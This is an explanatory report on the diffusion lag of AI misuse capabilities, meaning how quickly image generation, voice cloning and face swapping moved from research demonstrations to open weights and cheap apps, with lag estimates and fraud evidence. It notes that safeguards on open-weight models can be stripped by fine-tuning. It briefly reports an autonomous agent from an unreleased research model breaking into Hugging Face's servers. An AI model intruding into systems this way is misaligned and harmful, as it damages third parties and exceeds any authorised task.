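# How quickly frontier AI misuse capabilities become cheap tools that anyone can use

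## What is being timed, and how the delay is measured

The diffusion lag of an AI capability is the time between its first research demonstration and a later stage at which more people can use it. Cloning a voice, swapping a face in a video, generating a realistic photograph and writing a working exploit for a software flaw all began in research papers or inside systems that a single company controlled. Each later became software that strangers could download or rent, often with nobody monitoring how they used it. The lag is called an adaptation buffer when banks, police forces, software vendors and legislators can use it to prepare. In 2024 TIME quoted researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, who described the lag between closed and open models as "a window for policymakers and AI labs to assess frontier capabilities".

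### One capability, four dates

Image generation went from announcement to phone app in just under two years. The first demonstration came on 5 January 2021, when the American developer OpenAI introduced a model that draws pictures from written captions. Its announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), showed sample pictures but gave the public nothing to download. A second model had picked the samples as the best 32 of 512 attempts at each caption.

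In August 2022 the startup Stability AI finished Stable Diffusion, a rival to DALL·E. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), the company first gave it to just over a thousand researchers, and it lacked the filters that OpenAI's newer DALL·E 2 used to block pictures of public figures. The company released it to everyone on 22 August. The programmer Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, saw one crucial difference from OpenAI's models: "they released the whole thing". This open release came 594 days, or about nineteen and a half months, after DALL·E.

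Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the memory requirement at 6.9 gigabytes on a graphics card, which many gaming computers had. Installing the model was harder, particularly on Apple's machines. By 12 September, the technology writer Gruber (2022) was recommending Diffusion Bee, a free app with a one-click installer that its developer said needed no technical knowledge. The capability had therefore reached consumer-grade open availability three weeks after the open release.

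The commodity tool came in late November, when the photo app Lensa added a feature that turned selfies into painted portraits. The feature ran on Stable Diffusion and took Lensa to the top of Apple's App Store, as PetaPixel's *Photo Editing App Soars to Top of Apple Charts* (2022) reported. Customers uploaded 10 to 20 selfies and could get 50 portraits for $3.99; Artnet News counted 700,000 downloads in a month. This date is the least certain of the four. Stability AI's website already generated images from typed captions for free in August, so a strict reader could date the stage three months earlier. Lensa is the better marker of mass use because its customers came for portraits and didn't need to know about the model.

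### What people download when they download a model

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the outputs are good. DALL·E had 12 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights, code to load them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or an API (a connection for other programs). The developer can read the requests, refuse some, ban a customer or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. People often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's definition, as TIME noted, also requires the training data and code, which Meta withholds for its Llama models. The distinction hardly matters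 for misuse, which requires only the weights.

Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse, detect or block harmful use. Some are trained into the model's weights, and others are separate filters around it. Users of a closed model can only try to get past these safeguards from outside, but anyone with a copy of the model can delete the filters or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new examples to change its behavior, which can stop it from refusing requests. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a safety filter switched on, and told users in the same announcement that they could readily adjust its settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, and that nobody can undo a release. Open release is therefore treated as a separate stage, even when few people can use the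 file, because the developer can no longer enforce its rules from that day.

### Tests for each stage

| Stage | Who can get it | Hardware | Skill | Price | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Perhaps only its makers; the public sees a paper, demo or announcement | Any | Research team | Irrelevant | 5 January 2021 |
| Open release | Anyone can download code or weights | Any, up to a data centre | Possibly an engineer's | Free download | 22 August 2022 |
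| Consumer-grade open availability | Anyone | An ordinary gaming computer or cheaper | Enough to install an app | Free software | By 12 September 2022 |
| Commodity tool | Any customer, including a criminal service's | Phone or browser | None | Low | Late November 2022 |

The second row is met only when anyone can get access. Stability AI's release to a thousand researchers doesn't count, because the company chose them. A leak counts even if the developer never intended to release the model.

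The middle two stages nearly coincided for image generation, but they should be treated separately because they can be far apart for large language models. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but it recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run them. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions, Commey (2026) uses this case to argue that a model can be downloadable long before it is usable. He proposes recording four milestones for every model: announcement, access through the developer's servers, publication of the weights, and the date on which a particular kind of user gets it working, which would differ between a small hospital and a national laboratory.

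In 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI made the consumer-grade test fairly exact by asking whether a whole language model fits into the memory of a single gaming card that costs under $2,500. They assumed compression to about half a byte per parameter, set aside some 8.6 gibibytes for working memory and overhead, and got a ceiling of roughly 40 billion parameters on the best card then on sale. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 70 times that ceiling. The test is generous because most gamers do not own the best card, and because it assumes short texts, while models that reason at length need more memory.

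### The formula, and why one history gives several answers

For a capability threshold *S*, meaning a fixed level of performance, and a later stage *k*:

*lag(S, k) = date on which stage k first reaches S − date on which any system first publicly reached S*

Both sides of the comparison must use the same *S*. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why. When training becomes more efficient, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and every actor gets more performance for the same money, which it calls the performance effect. So a developer with a moderate budget eventually reaches the level that a rich one reached earlier, but by then the rich one has reached a higher level. Diffusion lag measures the access effect, so a short lag at *S* is compatible with a leader who stays far ahead.

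An invented history shows how much the choice of *S* and *k* matters. Suppose the capability is forging a named person's handwriting.

| Invented date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | A university paper shows forgeries that pass at a glance (level A) |
| July 2017 | Another group publishes code that reaches level A |
| November 2020 | A company's closed service produces forgeries that survive a bank clerk's comparison (level B) |
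| March 2021 | Weights that reach level B appear for download |
| July 2021 | The first cheap app goes on sale, at level B |

The lag from level B to open release is four months, and the lag from level A to a commodity tool is six years. Both figures are calculated correctly, so people can quote the four months to argue that controls on AI are hopeless, or the six years to argue that the worry is overblown. The lag for the July 2021 app alone is six years if measured from level A and eight months if measured from level B.

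The right threshold depends on the harm. If victims only glance at a letter, level A is enough to deceive them, and the later improvement matters little. If the fraud has to get past a clerk, nothing before November 2020 counts. Similarly, a single date for "AI hacking" would blur two different abilities. Commey argues that a model can adequately replace a stronger one at finding software flaws but not at carrying out an intrusion by itself.

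Even once the threshold is set, the measured delay depends on the rule for deciding when a newer model has matched it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared open and closed models day by day from January to May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times on resampled data. They counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, which gave an average gap of four months. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher would have given a gap of six months.

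### Where the measurement goes wrong

The threshold is easiest to choose after the fact, but that is also when the choice is least trustworthy. For Stable Diffusion, the delay is about six years if measured from the 2016 work on text-to-image synthesis that the OpenAI announcement credits as pioneering, but less than nineteen months if measured from DALL·E 2, which drew at four times the resolution of its predecessor. The remedy is to set a series of thresholds before checking which models reached them. *How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) does this for 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. On most of them, it sets a threshold at every fifth percentage point and measures the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so.

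The measurement still depends on judgement. Few benchmarks test every model, so the first open model recorded as crossing a threshold may not have been the first to do so. Ihle and colleagues had to exclude thresholds where an untested model would probably have changed the answer. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the initial calls, and humans overruled some of them. Ihle and colleagues also point to a winner's curse, in which the first model to cross a threshold tends to have had a lucky run. If testers try more closed models than open ones, luck will make the closed models' crossing date too early more often than the open models', and the gap will look longer than it is.

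Private capability has the opposite effect. A first demonstration is public by definition, but the developer may have had the ability for months. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download. According to Commey's account, OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that the company had not released and was testing with reduced safeguards. Outsiders learned what that model could do from the break-in and the inquiry that followed. The public date is still the right starting point for the adaptation buffer, since people don't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of, but it is too late for measuring how long a developer kept a capability to itself. The date of the open release can also be too late as an end point, because attackers who steal weights or buy access through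 an intermediary get the capability earlier.

Histories compiled from well-known cases will lean towards short lags. Voice cloning and face swapping are famous because they spread. A capability that stayed in the laboratory, because it was too expensive to copy or because no one wanted it, has no date of spread from which to calculate a lag, so it is usually left out. Commey, who plots the release dates of five models, warns that five cases can illustrate differences in timing but cannot establish how common each pattern is. A sounder sample would include every notable demonstration from a given year and follow all of them.

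Following all of them leaves some cases unfinished, which statisticians call right-censored. In an invented example, three of five capabilities reached open release after 6, 10 and 14 months, and the other two have gone 20 and 25 months without release. The three finished cases average 10 months, but the average for all five would be 15 even if the other two were released tomorrow. If we assume the chance of release is the same every month, the standard estimate of the average delay is the total months waited divided by the number of releases, which is 75 divided by 3, or 25 months. The median is more robust because more than half the cases have finished, so it stays at 14 months however long the other two take. None of this helps with a capability that will never spread, and we can't tell from the data whether either unreleased capability is one.

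### Looking back and looking forward

Censoring is most troublesome for the newest models, where every case is unfinished. Ihle and colleagues separate two questions that headlines tend to merge. The first is the size of the open-closed gap, which is how many months ago closed models were at the level of today's best open-weight model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it on several thresholds with the open-weight R1 on 20 January 2025, so the gap on that day was 4.3 months. The second is how long it will take an open-weight model to match today's best closed model. The second question is the one facing someone who must decide whether to release a model, but nobody can observe the answer yet.

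The two answers agree only if open and closed models improve at the same pace. Suppose open models trail by *D* points on some test, closed models gain *c* points a month and open models gain *o*. The backward-looking gap is *D/c* months and the forward-looking wait is *D/o* months. If open models trail by 12 points and gain 1.5 a month while closed models gain 2, open models are where closed models were six months ago but need eight months to reach where closed models are today. If open models improve faster than closed ones, the wait is shorter than the gap.

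Extending a trend in the backward-looking gap is riskier still. In mid-2026 the company Doubleword, partly as a joke, drew a straight line through the gaps on one popular index and published *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), using the date when the line reached zero. Ihle and colleagues had found that the gap on their own 17 benchmarks had been growing since January 2025. In mid-October, seven weeks before the predicted date, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page still listed the best open-weight model as 6 to 7 months behind on tests of hacking ability.

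## Voice cloning

Software that copies a person's voice from a few seconds of speech first appeared in research papers in early 2018. Six years later, a magician faked a phone message from the President of the United States using a website that charged as little as $5 a month. The stages came in a different order than in image generation, because people could rent software that made convincing clones long before they could download it.

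### How a system copies a voice

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's system, which is the easiest to follow because it consists of three networks, each trained separately.

The speaker encoder turns a recording into a vector, a list of 256 numbers that describes who is speaking and ignores what they say. Google trained it on 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people, without transcripts. Training pushed the vectors for two recordings of one person to point the same way, and those for different people to point in different directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors *u* and *v* point exactly the same way and falls as they diverge:

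*similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)*

The synthesiser turns this vector and the text to be spoken into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each pitch band at each moment. Google's spectrograms had 80 bands, with a new set of values every 12.5 milliseconds. The synthesiser uses the vector at every step, so the same sentence produces a different spectrogram for each speaker.

The vocoder then turns the chart into sound. Google used WaveNet, which its sister company DeepMind had introduced in September 2016. WaveNet produced good results but required a great deal of computation, because it predicts a recording one sample at a time and a second of audio can contain 24,000 samples.

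A few seconds of speech are enough because the encoder has already learned how voices vary and only has to identify how the new one differs from others. When Jia and colleagues increased the number of speakers used to train the encoder from 1,200 to 18,000, listeners' ratings of similarity rose from 2.23 to 3.03 out of 5. But the encoder describes each voice with 256 numbers, which can't capture everything about it. The system often got the accent wrong, and much more speech from the same person wouldn't have helped much.

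Microsoft's VALL-E removed this bottleneck in January 2023. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, started from a neural codec, a program that compresses audio into a short series of codes and can turn the codes back into sound. Their codec described each second of speech in 75 steps, with eight codes per step, and picked each code from a list of 1,024. A three-second sample therefore becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E treats these codes as a language model treats the opening of a text, and continues them:

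*p(next code | text to be spoken, codes of the sample, codes produced so far)*

One network predicts the first code of each step in order, and these codes determine most of the speaker's identity. A second network fills in the other seven codes for finer detail, and the codec converts the result to sound. Because the model works from the sample, the clone also reproduces the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room. When Wang and colleagues ran the first network without the sample, a software measure of similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

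The new design could also learn from much rougher data. Earlier systems used at most about 600 hours of speech, usually clean recordings. VALL-E learned from 60,000 hours of audiobooks and a speech recogniser's imperfect transcripts of them. Training took 16 data-centre graphics cards, which many universities and startups could afford.

### From hours of speech to three seconds

DeepMind trained the English voice of WaveNet, which was not a cloning tool, on about 25 hours of speech from one professional speaker. In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an editor that could insert new words into a recording using about 20 minutes of the speaker's speech, but never released it. In April 2017 the Montreal startup Lyrebird announced that it needed only one minute of audio to clone a voice.

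In February 2018 the Chinese company Baidu reduced the audio needed to clone a voice to a single clip. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared two methods. Fine-tuning a whole speech model on the clips took between half a minute and five minutes per voice and gave the better likeness when there were several clips. Using an encoder like Google's took under four seconds per voice.

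Google published sample recordings from its voice-cloning system in June 2018. A year later Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, posted Real-Time-Voice-Cloning, a working copy of Google's design with trained weights, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It could clone a voice from five seconds of audio, and within weeks it had a mode for graphics cards with about two gigabytes of memory. Any gaming computer could run it, though installing it required some familiarity with programming tools.

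| System | Date | Audio needed | Listener rating | Hardware for the user | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | September 2016 | About 25 hours | Naturalness 4.21 of 5 (real speech 4.55) | – | DeepMind |
| VoCo | November 2016 | 20 minutes | – | – | Adobe |
| Lyrebird | April 2017 | 1 minute | – | – | Lyrebird, at the announcement |
| Baidu | February 2018 | One or more short clips | Similarity 2.48 to 2.66 of 4 from one clip (real 3.91) | – | Baidu |
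| Google | June 2018 | 5 seconds | Similarity 3.28 of 5 (real 4.67) | – | Google |
| Real-Time-Voice-Cloning | June 2019 | 5 seconds | – | Gaming card | Anyone |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Similarity 4.38 of 5 (real 4.5) | – | Microsoft |
| ElevenLabs | January 2023 | About a minute | Taken for the real person about 80% of the time (2025 test) | Web browser | Any customer |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 seconds | – | OpenAI's servers | Chosen partners |
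| F5-TTS | October 2024 | Several seconds | Software scores only | Gaming card | Anyone |
| Qwen3-TTS | January 2026 | 3 seconds | Software scores only | Gaming card | Anyone |

A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable with the others. The rating scales also differ, so the ratings in that column don't form a single series.

The open models at the bottom of the table are small. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released under a licence permitting commercial use. The larger version has 1.7 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of what Epoch AI calculated a top gaming card can hold. It starts speaking about a tenth of a second after receiving text, fast enough for a live conversation. Open voice models, like open image models, can therefore run on consumer hardware almost as soon as they are released.

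Voice cloning still works better in some languages than in others. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) ran cloned speech through a speech recogniser and counted the wrong words. In Hebrew, the larger Qwen3-TTS got about nine words in ten wrong and the newer OmniVoice about a third, though OmniVoice got only 3% wrong in Vietnamese. A date for the arrival of open cloning based on English models will therefore be too early for Hebrew speakers.

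### When listeners accept a clone as the person

The most informative test of a commodity tool comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, March 2025). The researchers cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, which sells cloning through its website, using two short recordings of each person. Then 304 listeners, who were not told that some clips might be artificial, heard pairs of clips with different wording and said whether the same person was speaking. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83% when one clip was a clone, and 11% when the clips came from two people with similar voices.

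Another 300 listeners heard clips one at a time and judged whether each was real or artificial. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reported a weaker result for a newer commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. The study collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time. Even two real recordings of the same person, made on different occasions, were judged to match only 69% of the time. For two different people of similar age, gender and accent, the rate was 26%.

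Raw percentages from different tests therefore mean little. In Baidu's 2018 test, more than 70% of ratings put the clone and the original down as the same speaker when the system had ten clips to work from, which beats Sonic 3 on paper. A crude correction is to ask how far a clone gets from the score of a stranger to the score of the real person:

*acceptance = (clone − stranger) / (real − stranger)*

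Google's 2018 system gets (3.28 − 2.25) / (4.67 − 2.25), or 43%. Baidu's gets between 40% and 48% from one clip and at best 69% from ten. ElevenLabs gets 81% and Sonic 3 gets 77%, so the two recent studies' results are much closer on this measure than their headline numbers are. Wang and colleagues did not test strangers, but VALL-E would get 89% even if strangers had scored 3.45, as the older open model YourTTS did. That figure comes from six raters and audiobook voices, and VALL-E did worse on speakers with varied accents.

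Three quarters is a reasonable threshold for "listeners accept it as the person", but it was chosen after seeing the data. Neither of the independent tests would meet a threshold of 90%.

Sounding like a particular person is different from sounding human. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 real voices and their ElevenLabs clones to 50 British listeners, who labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones as human. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers made each clone from about four minutes of audio, discarding flawed outputs and trying again, as a careful fraudster would.

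Open models did almost as well as commercial ones in a much larger test. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game with clips from 138 speech systems, many of which did not imitate a particular person. Players spotted 61% of the fakes from commercial services and 66% of those from codec language models, the VALL-E type that dominates open releases. They spotted 77% of fakes from another group that includes F5-TTS, an open model released in October 2024. Overall, players caught 71% of fakes, down from 73% in a 2021 version of the game, but they correctly accepted only 64% of real recordings, down from 73%. Better fakes cannot easily explain the drop on real recordings, so people seem to have become more suspicious of all speech. The players were volunteers, though, and the earlier game used only 13 systems.

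None of these experiments reproduces a fraudulent phone call. Listeners are more accurate with familiar voices, and a mother knows her son's voice far better than a paid volunteer knows a stranger's. But a phone line hides defects that can be heard through headphones, and the victim is frightened and isn't comparing two clips.

### Two lags

The first threshold is imitating a voice, however poorly, from a few seconds of speech. Baidu demonstrated this in February 2018 and Jemine released his code in June 2019, so the diffusion lag to open release was 16 months. The lag is 12 months if measured from Google's paper, whose method Jemine copied. It is 31 months if measured from VoCo, but VoCo needed 20 minutes of audio, so it belongs to a different threshold.

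The second threshold is a clone that listeners accept as the person. VALL-E first demonstrated this in January 2023. It is harder to date when an open model reached the threshold, because the two recent listener tests of identity relied mainly on commercial services. Tang and Groh also had 152 listeners judge clones from an open model, CosyVoice 2, but that test covered only 60 pairs of clips from ten speakers, which is too few to establish a date. This estimate therefore relies on similarity scores computed by software. *RVCBench* (2026) gave StyleTTS 2, an open model from 2023, only 0.20 for similarity to the target speaker, against 0.50 for FishSpeech, which followed in 2024. In *FireRedTTS3* (2026), F5-TTS reached 67% similarity in English, two points behind the commercial MiniMax-Speech. The release of F5-TTS in October 2024 is therefore a plausible end point, which gives a lag of 21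 months, although another open model may have reached the threshold slightly earlier.

A stricter standard would require a direct comparison with a service that has passed a listening test. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen3-TTS produces a closer likeness than ElevenLabs in all ten languages it tested, though these are again software scores, and they come from the developer. By this standard, the date is January 2026 and the lag is 36 months. The best estimate for the delay to open release is therefore between 21 and 36 months. The lower figure is more likely because F5-TTS trailed a commercial product so closely.

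ElevenLabs opened a public trial of its voice-cloning tool in late January 2023, less than three weeks after the VALL-E paper. Nobody ran an identity test like Barrington's on that first version, so it may have fallen short of the threshold, but users were posting fake celebrity recordings within days. By January 2024 at the latest, the tool was good enough for the fake presidential call. The lag from VALL-E to a commodity tool was therefore at most a year and perhaps under a month, while open release took about two years. Measuring only the spread of downloadable weights would greatly overstate how much time society had.

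### Voice Engine and the services already on sale

OpenAI had its own cloning model, Voice Engine, by late 2022. OpenAI says in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that it showed the technology to senior policymakers from the summer of 2023 and used it to give ChatGPT a voice that September. Customers could pick from preset voices recorded by real people, but couldn't add one of their own.

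On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced that its Voice Engine tool could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, and that only a small group of partners would get access. Partners had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell audiences that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also suggested that banks stop using voices to confirm customers' identity. A year later OpenAI still had not released the tool to the public.

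This was a cautious form of staged release, and it probably stopped some people from misusing OpenAI's model. It can't have done much to delay voice cloning in general, because ElevenLabs had already been selling it for 14 months when OpenAI made its announcement. The warning to banks may have been more useful than withholding the model, since it applied to clones made with any tool.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six products. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) reports that four of them took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), these four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked customers to tick a box, or do something similar, to confirm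 that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better checks, but both were fallible. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports judged easy to get around.

Consumer Reports told a US Senate subcommittee that many of the companies had skipped two precautions: making the speaker read out a consent script, and collecting information that identifies the customer. Both are cheap. But the test measured only safeguards applied before a voice is cloned. A company can also trace a clone afterwards and ban the customer. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account behind the fake presidential call, but suspension can't stop someone who runs Qwen3-TTS at home, because they don't need an account.

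### What is known about voice fraud

The presidential call is the best-documented case of misuse, since investigators know who made the clone, with what tool, and for how much. In January 2024, as Barrington and colleagues recount, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a call in Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The political consultant Steven Kramer had paid the magician Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the telephone company that carried the calls $1 million. The call was meant to keep people from voting, so the case doesn't show how much money people steal with cloned voices.

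The role of voice cloning in the financial cases is less clear. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes said that a British energy firm had lost €220,000 after a caller imitated the head of its German parent company, apparently with AI. The call came in March, three months before Jemine's release, and no one published a recording or identified the software. In early 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. That loss is much better documented, but the fraudsters faked faces as well as voices, and it is impossible to tell how much the voices contributed.

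Figures for the total scale of voice-cloning fraud are weaker evidence still. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That figure includes scams by fake tax officials and scams sent by email or text message, and does not separate out cloned voices. Deloitte's often-repeated figure of $40 billion in American losses by 2027 is a forecast of fraud that any kind of generative AI might enable. In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, about a quarter of adults said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. McAfee sells protection against scams, and more importantly, its respondents had no way of knowing whether a voice was cloned.

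Some unknown share of the calls now blamed on AI must be people putting on a voice. Criminals were successfully phoning grandparents and pretending to be relatives in trouble long before voice cloning existed. Victims who say the caller sounded exactly like their grandson are sincere, but they can be mistaken. Tang and Groh's listeners, who were calm and had been asked to compare carefully, still mistook a different person for the same speaker 26% of the time.

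Specialists do report a change. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres, told Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the pace of such fraud and "the believability of the voice" had fundamentally changed. He is well placed to know, but he also has a commercial interest in the claim. Cloned-voice fraud certainly happens, and since 2023 it has required almost no money or skill, but there is no sound estimate of how much it costs. To produce one, banks or police would have to keep recordings of fraudulent calls and test a random sample for synthetic speech.

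## Face swapping and image generation

Face swapping reached the public by a different route from voice cloning. An anonymous hobbyist gave the first widely seen demonstration in late 2017, and by January 2018 a free program let other people make swaps on a gaming computer. No company could slow this down. Image generation, by contrast, began inside a company, and how long it took to reach the public depends on whether one counts from the first or the second of OpenAI's two models.

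### How one face replaces another

The hobbyist's design was an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder squeezes a picture into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, describe the version that became the standard tool. To swap the faces of two people, A and B, the software gives them one shared encoder and a decoder each:

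*training: face of A → shared encoder → decoder A → face of A*

*training: face of B → shared encoder → decoder B → face of B*

*swap: face of B → shared encoder → decoder A → face of A with B's expression*

Both decoders use the same encoder, so it learns to encode what the two faces have in common, such as the angle of the head and whether the mouth is open. Each decoder adds one person's skin, eyes and jaw. The pictures of A and B don't have to match in expression, so two ordinary videos are enough.

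Decoder A learns only from pictures of A. If none of them shows A from the left, the swap looks wrong whenever B is seen from the left. Petrov and colleagues note that larger sets of pictures generally give better results, and users gathered hundreds or thousands of video frames. In 2017, that much footage existed for actresses and politicians but for far fewer private people. Training also took hours or days, and the finished model worked only for that pair of faces. Hardware was a minor obstacle, since a graphics card with two gigabytes of memory could complete a project.

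Later methods need only one photograph, because someone has already trained the network on videos of many other people. *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation*, presented in December 2019, describes an influential early system that makes a still picture of one person move like a video of somebody else. *Low Bandwidth Video-Chat Compression using Deep Generative Models* (2020), which reuses the method to save data on video calls, explains how the method works. The network finds ten landmarks in the photograph and ten in each frame of the video. From the differences, it estimates how every part of the picture should move, and it bends an encoded version of the photograph to fit. It also marks areas the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth behind closed lips, and a decoder fills them in.

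That technique animates a face without replacing it. Tools that swap faces from a single photograph summarise the new face as a vector, as Google's voice encoder summarised a speaker. A network trained on many faces then redraws the new face over the old one. The switch to a single photograph probably mattered more to potential victims than any gain in sharpness, because many people have at least one picture online.

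### A hobbyist's tool made from published parts

The best-known academic demonstrations changed how a person's face moved, without swapping it for another. *Face2Face*, presented in June 2016, let an actor in front of a webcam control in real time the expressions of a person in an existing video. In July 2017 a group at the University of Washington used many hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses to synthesise video of him speaking, with mouth movements generated from a recording of his voice. Neither group published its software.

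In the autumn of 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. He told the technology site Motherboard, which reported on him in December, that he had used public pictures and open-source machine-learning libraries. Code spread among other users within weeks. In January 2018 one of them released FakeApp, a free Windows program that let people swap faces using a few menus. The software had already spread widely online when Reddit closed the forum that February.

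| System | Date | Pictures of the target | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face2Face | June 2016 | A video | Its makers |
| Synthesised Obama | July 2017 | Many hours of video | Its makers |
| Reddit "deepfakes" code | Late 2017 | Hundreds or more | People who could program |
| FakeApp | January 2018 | Hundreds or more | Anyone with a gaming computer |
| DeepFaceLab | 2018 | Hundreds or more | Anyone with a gaming computer |
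| ZAO | August 2019 | One | Phone users in China, with preset film clips |
| First Order Motion Model | December 2019 | One | People who could program |
| roop | May 2023 | One | Anyone with a gaming computer |
| Deep-Live-Cam | August 2024, when it became popular | One | Anyone with a gaming computer, live on a webcam |

DeepFaceLab shows most clearly where the popular tools came from. Seven of its eleven authors gave their affiliation as "freelancer", and only two worked at a university. Petrov and colleagues attribute its success to "weaving previous ideas" into a design that balanced speed with ease of use. They took the face detector, the landmark finder and the network that cuts out hair and glasses from published papers. The formula that lines faces up dates from 1991, and the technique that blends the edges dates from 2003. Users trained the swapping model at home on pictures they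 had collected. Neither the developers nor the users copied or needed a frontier model, so it would have made no difference if a leading laboratory had withheld its weights.

The University of Washington's caution can't have delayed face swapping much either, because the hobbyist solved a different problem with a simpler method. The diffusion lag to consumer-grade open availability was about three months, from the first Reddit videos to FakeApp. Face2Face came 19 months before FakeApp, but it is the wrong starting point because it changed a person's expression rather than their identity. For controlling the expression of a real face, the better end point is the code of the First Order Motion Model, which came 42 months after Face2Face. Even that comparison overstates the later system's quality, because its pictures were small and often distorted.

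Face swapping from a single photograph took longer to become easy. Israeli researchers demonstrated it in August 2019 with FSGAN, a system that needed no training on either face. Academic groups had released usable code by 2021. Roop, which packaged an existing open swapping model for ordinary users, followed in May 2023, 45 months after FSGAN. Other programmers extended roop's code into Deep-Live-Cam, which puts the face from one photograph onto the person at the webcam. It became one of the most popular projects on GitHub in August 2024, five years after FSGAN.

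ZAO, a Chinese phone app that put a customer's selfie into famous film scenes, launched in the same month as FSGAN. Petrov and colleagues name it among the commercial apps that did most to spread face swapping. The company chose the clips, which ruled out the worst uses, so ZAO is only a partial case of a commodity tool for misuse. But as with ElevenLabs for voices, a company's service was available years before comparable software that people could run at home.

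These dates are less certain than the ones for voice cloning because they record what a tool could do, not how many people it fooled. Petrov and colleagues compared their DeepFaceLab swaps with older ones on 500 videos, measuring how well the new face kept the pose and expression of the original. DeepFaceLab did better than the original Reddit method, which they called poor, but neither measure shows whether a viewer would have believed the result. Skill also mattered: the visual-effects artist Chris Umé, one of the paper's eleven authors, later used a professional impersonator and weeks of editing to make the Tom Cruise videos that went viral in 2021.

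### Why an image generator fits on a gaming card

Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 are both diffusion models. During training, a program mixes pictures with random noise in varying proportions:

*noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise*

The picture is almost clean when *a* is near 1 and almost pure noise when *a* is near 0. The network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and repeats the same step, usually a few dozen times. In each step, it uses the caption to predict the noise, then removes a little of it.

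A diffusion model needs a lot of computation if each step has to process every pixel. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process into a compressed space. An autoencoder first learns to shrink pictures and restore them with little visible loss. The diffusion model then works on the small version, and the autoencoder's decoder enlarges the result once, at the end. In Stable Diffusion the small version is a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The reduction in computation, though not exactly 48-fold, was large enough for home computers to run the model.

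Training remained expensive. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that the company trained the model over a month on 4,000 data-centre chips. Unlike face swapping, image generation at this quality could spread only because an organisation was able to pay for the training and willing to give away the result.

### The lag from each closed model

| Earlier model | First demonstration | Time until Stable Diffusion (22 August 2022) |
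|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | 5 January 2021 | 594 days, or 19.5 months |
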